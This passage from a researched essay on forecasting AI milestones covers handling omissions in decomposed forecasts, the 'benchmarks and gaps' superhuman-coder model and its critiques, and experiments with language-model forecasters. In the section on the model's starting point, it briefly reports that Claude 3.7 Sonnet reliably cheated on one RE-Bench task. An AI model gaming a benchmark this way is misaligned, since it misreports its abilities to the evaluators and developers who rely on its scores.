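Support theory also predicts the opposite error for items on the list. Naming a prerequisite draws attention to a way of failing, which makes failure seem more likely. A long list can therefore make a forecaster too pessimistic about the prerequisites it names and too optimistic about those it omits. How much the list contains determines which error is larger. A list of routes to the milestone has the reverse effect, because each named route draws attention to a way of succeeding.

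### An explicit remainder

The simplest way to guard against omissions is to add an entry for everything not on the list. If the forecast multiplies probabilities, this entry is the probability that all the unlisted prerequisites arrive in time, given that the listed ones do.

Adding a line for unlisted items is not enough. Participants in the car experiments had such a line and a written warning that the list was probably incomplete, but they still gave unlisted items only 30% to 49% of the correct share. A forecaster can't fix this by simply doubling or tripling the share for unlisted items, because the shortfall depended on how much the researchers had removed from the list, and a small share is correct if the list is complete.

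A forecaster may get a better figure by turning the forecast into a fault tree. Suppose the listed prerequisites have a 50% chance of all arriving by the end of 2030. The forecaster imagines that 2030 has ended without the milestone and asks how often something that isn't on the list would be the only reason. If the answer is 20% of cases, the listed items account for the other 80%, so the total probability of failure is

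0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625.

The probability of the milestone is then 37.5%, which corresponds to a remainder of 0.75 in the product. But suppose the forecaster has underestimated the share of unlisted reasons by half, roughly as the mechanics did, and the right share is 40%. The probability of failure is then 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 83%. That leaves the milestone a 17% chance, so an error that looks modest in the question about causes more than halves the forecast.

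If availability is the main problem, searching for missing items before choosing the number should help. A forecaster who has written down five plausible omissions can base the remainder on them, even if none deserves its own line.

### Comparison with past projects

Records of similar projects include the effects of everything that went wrong, whether or not anyone had listed it. Slovic and colleagues note that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, but engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. If an engineer lists a dam's possible faults and arrives at one chance in 3,000, that estimate accounts for only a tenth of the historical risk. Unless this dam is unusually safe, the other nine-tenths must come from faults the engineer left out or underestimated.

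According to *Backward Planning*, people underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. The forecaster therefore has to calculate a correction from past projects instead of just bearing them in mind. If a company's earlier projects took on average 1.5 times as long as the sum of their listed steps, a new project with 20 months of listed steps should take about 30. The extra 10 months cover both forgotten and underestimated steps, so adding another allowance for unknown unknowns would count the same delays twice.

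Finding projects that are similar enough is difficult. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen had seven teams of professionals estimate software projects in different ways. He found that estimating a project as a whole worked well mainly when the team could recall a very similar completed project. Otherwise he recommended adding up estimates for the parts. No company has yet replaced all its programmers with AI, so a forecaster of that milestone has no close match to compare it with.

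Software projects usually run late, so their managers know to move estimated completion dates later. AI forecasters could look to earlier forecasts for a similar correction, but some of those dates were too early and others too late, so they don't show whether to move a new forecast earlier or later.

### Checklists

Software teams also use checklists of work that estimators often forget, such as documentation, data migration, and fixing faults found in testing. Like the full car tree, a checklist names items that people know about but might not remember, and the car experiments suggest that this makes a large difference. Teams learn which items to list from what they forgot on earlier projects, so a checklist helps less on new kinds of work.

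A more general checklist can name types of omission instead of specific items. Slovic and colleagues list ways experts have overlooked paths to disaster. The table pairs five of these oversights with questions someone could ask when listing prerequisites for automated coding.

| What experts overlooked | Case | Question about automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Inadequately trained operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems at Three Mile Island | Can managers describe the work clearly enough for AI systems to do it? |
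| How a system works as a whole | Loss of pressure in the DC-10's cargo compartment destroyed vital controls | Do skills that work separately also work together on one project? |
| Slow, cumulative effects | The damage that acid rain does to ecosystems was slow to come to light | Do small faults in AI-written code build up over months? |
| People's response to safety measures | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose | Will companies restrict AI systems' access as the systems become more capable? |
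| One cause behind several failures | A single fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Do several prerequisites depend on the same technique or supplier? |

Such questions produce only candidate prerequisites, and the forecaster still has to decide whether the milestone needs each one. People also give an item more weight when it is split into two, so a forecaster who divides the technical obstacles into twelve items and the commercial ones into two may overrate the technical ones.

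### Pooling independent lists

Several people can each write a list without seeing the others', then combine the lists. If each list independently has a 60% chance of including any given prerequisite, two lists together include 84% of the prerequisites on average, and five include 99%.

Real lists will do worse, because some prerequisites are much easier to think of than others. Suppose a milestone has 20 prerequisites, and each forecaster has a 90% chance of listing each of the 12 obvious ones and a 10% chance of listing each of the eight obscure ones. One list then contains 58% of the prerequisites on average, about the same as before. But five lists together contain only 76%, because they include nearly all the obvious items and just over three of the obscure ones. Adding people who find different things obvious helps more than adding people with the same background. Repeated rollouts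 from one language model may have the same weakness as lists from people who trained together.

Pooling lists also combines their mistakes. If each of five forecasters adds two unnecessary items that nobody else names, the combined list contains ten. The group can remove some by asking of each item whether the milestone could happen without it. Deleting every item that only one person named would be a poor shortcut, because it would also remove most of the obscure prerequisites the group found.

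### Estimating the missing items from overlap

Comparing two independent lists also helps estimate how many items both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later catch more. If half of the second catch has marks, they infer that the first catch contained about half of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults remain after two reviewers read a program.

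Suppose one forecaster lists 12 prerequisites for a milestone, another lists 10, and 6 items appear on both lists. The first forecaster found 6 of the second's 10 items, which suggests that the first list covers 60% of all the prerequisites. The estimated total is therefore

12 ÷ 0.6 = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together, the lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different items. The estimate is that both forecasters missed four.

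This calculation assumes that

- both forecasters are listing prerequisites for the same milestone, defined in the same way
- every listed item is a real prerequisite
- the analyst can tell when two differently worded items are the same
- one forecaster's naming an item doesn't make the other more or less likely to name it
- all the prerequisites are equally easy to think of, at least for one of the forecasters.

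Even if every assumption holds, the estimate is rough. With 20 prerequisites and lists of these lengths, there is a 48% chance that the overlap will be five or seven instead of six. An overlap of five gives an estimate of seven missing items, and an overlap of seven gives about two. The analyst can cause the same change by overlooking one match or counting a false one. Such mistakes are a serious problem for lists of AI capabilities, because these lists divide abilities such as memory in very different ways.

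The last two assumptions are the least realistic, and when either fails, the estimate is usually too low. In the example with 12 obvious and 8 obscure prerequisites, two lists would have about 11.6 items each and share about 9.8. Together they would contain 13.4, so between six and seven prerequisites would be on neither list, nearly all of them obscure. But the formula gives a total of 13.7, which implies that almost nothing is missing. Shared training also makes the estimate too low. Unnecessary items make it too high, because they seldom appear on both lists and so lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap.

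The overlap method is therefore more useful for warning that lists are incomplete than for measuring how much they leave out. If two forecasters with similar backgrounds have few items in common after the analyst has checked the matches and removed unnecessary items, both lists are probably far from complete. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

A forecaster who accepts the estimate still has to convert a number of items into a probability. Suppose the 16 listed prerequisites have a combined probability of 50%. If the four missing ones are on average as likely to arrive in time as the listed ones, given everything before them, the result is

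0.5^(20 ÷ 16) = 0.5^1.25 = 0.42.

The remainder is then 0.42 ÷ 0.5, or 0.84. That would be too severe if progress on the listed items usually also produces the missing ones, and too generous if the forecasters missed those four because nobody has started working on them.

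## A full example: the 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published a model called "benchmarks and gaps" alongside the AI 2027 scenario. It forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder, a system that can do all of an AI company's programming quickly and cheaply. The model has every part of a decomposition: a list, an estimate for each item, a rule for combining the estimates and a remainder.

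Lifland and Jurkovic also built a simpler model, which extends METR's time-horizon trend to the level they think a superhuman coder needs. Lifland trusts this model less because a single number has to cover every difficulty that METR's tasks don't test, whereas Benchmarks and gaps treats each one separately. He thinks a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he sets the requirement at ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He raised it partly to cover the untested difficulties and partly because the people METR timed were not the best experts.

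### The starting point

The model starts when AI systems saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster on a chip. Tasks are scored automatically, and people who worked for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of the seven tasks, one because AI systems can succeed at it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on the other five, higher than about 95% of human attempts, at no more than human cost. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

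Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past record scores, and it reached 1.5, the score that counted as saturation, in 2026. Such a curve needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early scores, so they assumed one of about 2.0. With any ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never have reached saturation. The simulation drew dates from ranges that the forecasters chose after seeing the curve, rather than from the curve itself. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ran only from August 2025 to November 2026.

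### Seven gaps

A system that has just saturated RE-Bench can handle eight-hour tasks that change about 250 lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic listed six difficulties between that system and a superhuman coder, plus a line for anything else. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two professional forecasters.

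| Gap | What the system must now handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | FutureSearch minus Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Engineering complexity | Changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
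| Parallel projects | Several connected codebases | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times the copies, each thirty times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Other | Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | +32.1 |

The "other" line supplies about 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's.

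Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the first gap and for cost and speed than for the other gaps. They calculated the first gap from the required time horizon and how quickly the horizon doubles. In Lifland's central estimates, AI systems have a horizon of about 2.7 hours at 80% reliability when they saturate RE-Bench, they need a horizon of about 89 hours, and the horizon doubles every three months. Going from 2.7 to 89 hours takes five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation draws each value from a wide range and gives a median of 18 months.

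For each of the other gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80% interval and used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The median is then the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. Lifland's interval for feedback loops is 0.8 to 45 months, so his median is √(0.8 × 45) = 6. The mean is much higher:

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(45 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 2.563 = 1.57.

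This gives about 21 months, because a small chance of a very long delay raises the mean but not the median.

The 42.5 months in the table is therefore not Lifland's median for the total. Suppose two independent steps each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability. Each step's median is 3 months, but the median of the total is 10 months, not 6, because one slow step can make the total long. Lifland's medians for the six gaps after the first add up to 24.5 months, and his means for the same gaps add up to about 68. The median of the total lies between these two figures.

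The median of the total depends on how closely the gaps are related. If the two steps in the example always took the same time, the median of the total would be exactly 6 months. Lifland and Jurkovic draw the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, since an obstacle that makes one capability hard to reach probably makes others hard too. This keeps the median of the total closer to the sum of the medians than independent draws would, but makes extreme totals more likely.

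### Why FutureSearch expected larger gaps

FutureSearch's medians add up to about 32 months more than Lifland's. About 9 of those months come from "other" and 23 from the listed gaps. FutureSearch gave a lower figure than Lifland only for the time horizon, one of the two gaps with better data. The forecasters disagreed most about feedback loops, where the evidence was much weaker.

Lifland built his estimate for feedback loops from three guesses. AI systems score higher on RE-Bench when they generate several answers and keep the best, a method called best-of-K, which needs an automatic score. He guessed that losing this method would set them back by 1 to 18 months. He guessed that this setback was 5% to 50% of the full gap to tasks whose results are truly hard to judge, so the full gap is 2 to 20 times as long. He also expected the earlier stages to have covered 50% to 90% of this gap, because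 any very large project involves some poor feedback. Combining these ranges gives 0.8 to 45 months.

Jurkovic's estimate shows how much the optimistic end of an interval can affect the median. He reasoned that best-of-K was worth 4 to 8 months and accounted for about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months. Earlier stages would cover about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. But he thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over to vaguer ones, so he lowered the optimistic end. His final interval of 0.5 to 18 months has a median of 3 months. If he had put the optimistic end at 2 months, the median would have been 6.

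Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls this gap his team's biggest crux. AI systems learn from human ratings, models that imitate those ratings, and automatic tests. If a project takes a person six months, researchers may need about as long to produce an example of it or check an AI system's attempt. Schwarz therefore finds it hard to imagine a company developing the ability much faster than that. Researchers could prepare many examples at once, but a second round of training based on the results of the first would add months. His argument makes Jurkovic's estimate of 3 months seem short, but it doesn't establish 18 months, because systems that have already learned to manage month-long projects may need few new examples.

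Lifland estimated the time needed to handle greater engineering complexity by extending a trend. The new stage doubles the number of lines the system changes and multiplies the size of the files by 25. He treated the combination as a fourfold increase, or two doublings at three months each, and then halved the six months because the other difficulties stay fixed. Schwarz objects that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of work from a smaller change, so the trend may not apply. Companies might need new training methods and large amounts of artificial training data.

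Schwarz expected the price of AI output to fall about tenfold a year, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic used figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that suggested about fiftyfold. A thirtyfold fall would take about 18 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. Lifland also expected systems to need less output for each task, which would shorten the time needed.

Lifland later realised that he had estimated this gap by reasoning about speed and cost, although the definition concerns speed and the number of copies. Assuming that a tenfold speed-up is worth a hundredfold increase in copies, a superhuman coder needs the equivalent of 30 × 30², or 27,000, times as much parallel labour. When he redid the calculation, he got about 9 months using RE-Bench data and 22 using Epoch's, compared with his published median of 6.9. This was an estimation error, since everyone's list included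 "cost and speed".

### What a shared list hides

FutureSearch adopted Lifland and Jurkovic's method and list of steps, so comparing the three sets of estimates shows where the forecasters disagree about the size of a gap, but not whether the list is missing one. Methods that estimate omissions from the overlap between lists don't work here, because they need lists that were made independently. If all three forecasters had overlooked an eighth gap, their estimates for the other seven could have matched perfectly and still added up to too short a time.

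Only the "other" line covers suspected omissions from the list, and the forecasters give little reasoning for it. Lifland and Jurkovic mention only unknown unknowns. The reasons printed for FutureSearch's 14.7 months duplicate its reasons for the feedback gap. Schwarz's later post is more specific about FutureSearch's leading candidate for an omission, communication among agents. He writes that even when people have chosen the project, the agents must decide which approach to try first, which agent does which part, and how to combine the results.

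Some of this work could also belong under "parallel projects". Memory is similarly hard to place. It has no line on the list, but FutureSearch mentions it under feedback loops, because a system with vague instructions has to keep track of what dozens of people in a company want as their priorities change. A forecaster who thinks the list lacks an item can therefore allow for it by adding time to a listed one. Some of the 23 months of disagreement about listed gaps may be an allowance for unlisted ones, so the 23 and the 9 do not measure estimation error and omission separately. They also measure only how far the forecasters differ from one another, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

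In AI Futures' December 2025 update, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, names continual learning and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods. Neither is listed separately among the seven gaps, so they may be further omissions. But Kokotajlo doubts that automated AI research needs either of them, because companies could update their models often and combine what many copies learn on the job. If he is right, continual learning would have been an unnecessary addition to the list.

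### From months of progress to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the gaps in months at the 2024 pace of progress, but they expected that pace to change. They assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI systems would increasingly speed up the work on algorithms as the gaps closed. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times.

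Two adjustments make the forecast date later. From 2029, computing power grows half as fast, and human researchers' contribution also slows because companies can't keep expanding their staff at the same rate. The model then subtracts about a month because companies have better systems internally than those they have released.

The resulting medians were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. All three then moved their overall forecasts later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033, to allow for factors outside the model. FutureSearch's reasons included government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and companies not making superhuman coders their top priority. Each forecaster therefore allowed for the unexpected twice, on the "other" line and again after the simulation.

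The code that converted months of progress into dates had a bug. Suppose AI systems currently multiply the speed of algorithmic work by 1.1, and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Lifland meant to interpolate between the speed-ups above normal, which are 0.1 and 7.5. Halfway through the gaps, the multiplier should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

The code interpolated between the full multipliers instead:

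√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Algorithms make up half of progress, so the overall pace at that point was about 2.0 times normal instead of 1.4. Ten months of progress took about 5 calendar months when it should have taken 7.

The blogger titotal exposed the bug by running the model backwards. For earlier years it produced multipliers below 1, which would mean AI tools had made researchers slower than having no AI. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published by AI Futures in December 2025, calculates that fixing the bug made the median about nine months later in the simpler time-horizon model. Lifland and Jurkovic repeat that figure in their description of the benchmarks and gaps model, where the effect may differ somewhat.

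This was a combination error, and checking the list or the size of each gap would not have revealed it. Nine months is more than Lifland's allowance for "other", although that allowance is measured in months at the 2024 pace.

### The rest of titotal's critique

Titotal's main target was the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only

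4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, which titotal considered a sign that the curve was arbitrary. AI Futures replied in the *Response* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also make the first doubling take longer. The *Response* argues that how easily the horizon doubles depends on what AI systems can already do, so a system with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier and slower part of the curve.

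AI Futures also gave reasons to expect doublings to get easier. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. Very long tasks also depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks. Lifland had given accelerating growth a 45% chance, and the *Response* concludes that this was too low. These arguments support eventual acceleration better than they support the particular rate of 10% per doubling, which AI Futures admits it chose without considering many alternatives.

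The choice of curve matters much less in benchmarks and gaps than in the simpler model, partly because the horizon has to double only about five times after RE-Bench. If the first doubling takes three months, five equal doublings take 15 months and five accelerating ones take 12.3 months. The other six gaps have no such curve, although the speed-up from AI research still shortens them.

Titotal also thought the RE-Bench stage was unnecessary, since a forecaster could start from the current time horizon instead. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed this might be right. The stage was left over from a version they had designed before METR published its time-horizon measurements. Starting from RE-Bench also meant guessing the horizon and its doubling time on an uncertain future date, whereas METR's measurements provided current values for both.

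Titotal's broadest objection was that many different curves fit the same few data points, and that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong evidence for its structure. AI Futures agreed that many curves fit, but replied that people deciding whether to start law school, for example, have to assume something about when powerful AI will arrive, and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone. This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the gap estimates more accurate, and there are no past superhuman coders to test them against.

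### How the forecast changed

In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The table shows how each change affected the benchmarks-and-gaps median. The effects come from separate simulations and are accurate only to a month or two, so they don't add up exactly to the total change of 15 months.

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Research gets harder as easy improvements run out | 8 months later |
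| New forecast of growth in research staff | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings accelerate | 1 month later |
| Acceleration becomes more likely at longer horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Software's share of progress rises from 50% to 55% | 3 months earlier |

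None of these changes added a gap to the list or revised Lifland's estimates for the six gaps after the first. Most concern how quickly companies make progress. The largest corrects an assumption that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the rate of improvement. Critics could find such problems by examining the equations and code, but a missing prerequisite is much harder to find this way. The revisions therefore don't show that the list was complete.

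In December 2025, AI Futures replaced both April models. The new model extends METR's trend to the horizon that the forecasters think full coding automation requires, and adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI. It no longer adds up the seven gaps, so forecasters have to account for difficulties that were once listed separately mainly in their estimate of the required horizon. If they forget one, the mistake will look like a poor estimate of that horizon.

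AI Futures compared the new model only with the simpler April model, using Lifland's estimates. With every input at its median and an accelerating time horizon, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. Smaller speed-ups from AI before the milestone account for about two of the five years. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds another year, and so does including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model ignored. Changes to various estimates, mostly about the time horizon, account for the last year. AI Futures says these improvements to its modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

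In April, Lifland personally forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028, because he suspected the model had unknown problems. By December, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. This supports adjusting a model's output to allow for unknown problems, but the evidence is his own later judgment rather than an observed outcome.

The next update instead moved the forecasts earlier. According to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030.

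| Published | Milestone | Model's median, Lifland's estimates | Lifland's overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2030 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Not given | Mid-2030 |

The last two rows use the weaker milestone, so Lifland's return to 2030 does not mean that he returned to his original forecast.

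In early 2026, the AI 2027 team also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measured progress averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace across categories and 75% across the 15 individual predictions, but seven of those concerned computing power. In the scenario, coding is fully automated in early 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in late 2027, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates are earlier than the model's original median of December 2028, because the scenario describes a faster future than Lifland's median forecast. Slower progress than in the scenario therefore isn't evidence that he underestimated the gaps.

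### Which gaps can now be checked

RE-Bench saturation is the easiest part to check, because it has a numerical threshold and the tasks already exist. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026, so his forecast can be checked sooner than Lifland's or FutureSearch's.

The time-horizon gap can be partly checked. If GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person a work week, as Faisal reports, and horizons at 80% reliability are still four to six times shorter than at 50%, its 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours. That is more than three doublings short of Lifland's central requirement of 89 hours. The real gap is probably larger, because the forecasting model compares AI systems with top experts, while METR's timings come from a wider range of skilled people.

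Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that no existing benchmark could settle their predictions for the next four gaps, because AI systems would saturate all the relevant ones first. OpenAI has measured its agents on research tasks from real company projects, and in October 2026 they completed 35% of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours. But a single task can combine a large codebase, vague goals and specialist knowledge. A low success rate therefore shows that some of the gaps remain, but not which ones or how many months they will take to cross.

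Researchers could measure the feedback gap by tracking how many months AI performance on the tasks METR classes as messy lags behind performance on tidier ones. In a rough version of this comparison, Jurkovic found that on tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in December 2024 was about 10%, which AI systems had passed on tidier tasks seven months earlier. On shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months. Repeating the comparison with newer systems and longer tasks would show whether 3, 6 or 18 months is the most realistic estimate of the gap, although a messy task may still come with more guidance than an engineer gets at work.

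Analysts can also measure part of the cost gap by tracking whether the price of a fixed level of coding ability falls closer to tenfold or fiftyfold a year. They can't yet measure the gap itself, because it begins only when a system can do all of a company's coding at roughly human cost and speed.

The "other" line can only be checked last. Its true length is the time between a system crossing all six named gaps and qualifying as a superhuman coder, which is zero if it qualifies immediately. Otherwise, engineers will be able to see what is still missing and whether anyone had suspected it.

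## Lists and estimates made by language models

A language model can carry out every step of a decomposition, from writing the list and searching the web for evidence on each item to estimating the items and combining the estimates. It can do this for hundreds of questions, so researchers can run an experiment that would be very slow with human experts. They have the model forecast many short-term questions with and without a list, wait a few months, and compare the scores. The questions in such experiments mostly concern politics, business and sport, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasting AI milestones.

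### Sub-questions with their own research

FutureSearch, the company whose forecasters expected the longest gaps before a superhuman coder, ran an experiment of this kind. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, such as whether Britain's Sentencing Bill would become law by 31 December. They then picked 500 at random and forecast each in two ways.

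In the simpler method, GPT-5 searched the web and wrote up its findings, and Gemini 3 Pro read them and gave a probability. In the longer method, an agent also wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then read these results and the original research before giving its probability.

The agent's instructions called for sub-questions that would help with the final forecast, differ from one another and have uncertain answers. For the Sentencing Bill, a good sub-question might be whether the House of Lords will finish with the bill by mid-December, which is a prerequisite. Another might be whether ministers will promise a date, which is informative even though the bill could pass without a promise. A question about a stage the bill is almost certain to clear would not qualify, even if the stage is necessary.

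GPT-5 forecast each sub-question without access to the original question, so its probabilities were unconditional and unsuitable for the chain rule. Gemini 3 Pro did not have to multiply them, however. Its prompt recommended using the sub-forecasts if they helped, without anchoring on them too much, so the model used its own judgment to combine them.

| 500 questions | Without sub-questions | With sub-questions |
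|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The last two rows come from sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability. Calibration error measures how far each group's average forecast is from the share of its events that happened. Discrimination measures how much those shares differ from the overall rate, and so how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't. The three rows are related:

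Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

The uncertainty term, about 0.206 here, depends only on how often the events happen. Better calibration improved the score by 0.018, and weaker discrimination worsened it by 0.008.

The gain came from more realistic probabilities rather than better discrimination. Discrimination should have improved if the sub-questions had mainly supplied considerations that the forecaster would otherwise have missed. All the models tested leaned towards "yes". Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. Sub-questions may have corrected some of this lean, and lowering every forecast might have produced part of the same gain.

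These components are not very stable, though. Without sub-questions, the same forecaster had a calibration error of 0.013 on all 1,499 questions, half its error on the 500. The overall improvement is also uncertain. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the 500 questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but 94.4% falls just short of the usual 95%, even for a one-sided test.

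The improvement can't be attributed entirely to the list, because the forecasts with sub-questions also used more research. GPT-5 did most of that extra research two days after the main research, when more news was available. A fairer comparison would give the simpler method the same number of extra searches on the same day, without sub-questions to guide them.

Changing the model that gave the final probability made a larger difference. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, although both read the same research by GPT-5. The 0.015 gap can only come from how the two models turned that evidence into probabilities.

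### Decomposition without research

Sub-questions might also help by organising what a model already knows. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 short prompts that each added one piece of advice or information to a plain request for a probability. It used four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 100 questions with answers due in December 2024. The models could draw only on the prompt and their training. A second study, with two more models, tested longer prompts.

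| Advice in the prompt | Change in Brier score | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 | 0.774 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 | 0.774 |
| Split the forecast into time periods | −0.008 | 0.774 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 | 0.774 |
| Estimate the main components and combine them | +0.008 | 0.774 |
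| Give new odds in case related statements are true (second study) | +0.023 | 0.01 |
| Update step by step with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | Below 0.001 |

Negative numbers are improvements. None of the three prompts that split the question made a significant difference, and two of the three estimates suggest worse forecasts. A modest benefit is still possible, because the published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.019 to +0.003 for splitting the forecast into time periods, which includes a gain as large as the 0.009 at FutureSearch. Some of the questions were also poorly suited to decomposition, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature in a week's time.

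The contrast with the FutureSearch result suggests that sub-questions help mainly by directing research. This evidence is weak because the two experiments also used different models and questions.

The prompt about related statements, written by expert forecasters, comes closest to the conditional estimates that a decomposition needs. It instructs the model to think of two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely, give new odds for the event if each statement is true, and settle on a final answer. For an event M and a statement S, the correct combination is

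P(M) = P(M given S) × P(S) + P(M given not S) × (1 − P(S)).

With this prompt, the model has to estimate only the first of these quantities, not how likely S is or how likely M is without S. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%. Among the models for which Schoenegger and colleagues report an average across all prompts, those averages were between 41.5% and 44.8%. Imagining that a statement is true may have raised the models' answers. In a simpler analysis, the harm from this prompt was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

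The two prompts about similar past cases did best. Their benefit was significant in the simpler analysis, even after correction, but not in the main one. Like records of past projects, frequencies from similar cases reflect obstacles that nobody listed. Bosse and colleagues noticed, for example, that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether the plan would be carried out within three months almost always ended in "no".

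### Contradictions between estimates

A model that estimates each item separately can produce probabilities that cannot all be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models for ten kinds of contradiction, including violations of the chain rule. In the chain rule check, a model estimates the three factors for a set of three events and separately estimates the chance that all three will happen. In the invented example of three coding prerequisites, the factors multiply to 50.4%, so a model that put the chance of all three at 60% would contradict itself.

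Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. The threshold for failing a check is a contradiction as large as giving an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%.

Models with smaller contradictions also made more accurate forecasts. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score was above 0.9. However, a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so removing contradictions might not make a forecast more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that generates related questions and adjusts a model's forecasts until they agree. The adjusted forecasts contradicted one another less on the checks that the program was designed for, but not on other checks,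 and they were no more accurate.

Consistency checks don't reveal an omission directly, because a model can give perfectly consistent probabilities for three prerequisites of a milestone that needs four. But a forecaster can use the same idea to find the remainder that a model's answers imply. If the listed items are all necessary, then

P(milestone) = P(all listed items) × P(milestone given all listed items).

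Suppose a model's estimates for the listed items multiply to 50.4%, but its direct forecast for the milestone is 35%. The implied remainder is 0.35 ÷ 0.504, or 0.69. If the direct forecast is above 50.4%, either an estimate is wrong or the list includes something unnecessary. The direct forecast may also be wrong, but a mismatch is a reason to recheck the list.

Such checks are particularly useful for distant milestones because they can be done before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028.

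### Asking a model what its forecast will depend on

The simplest way to get a list from a model is to ask for one before it starts forecasting. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether such a list matches what the model's forecasts later depend on. Their method uses the variation among a model's answers to the same question. A rollout is one complete answer, including the reasoning behind it. They define a crux as a sub-question on which rollouts disagree and whose answer could have changed the rollouts' conclusions.

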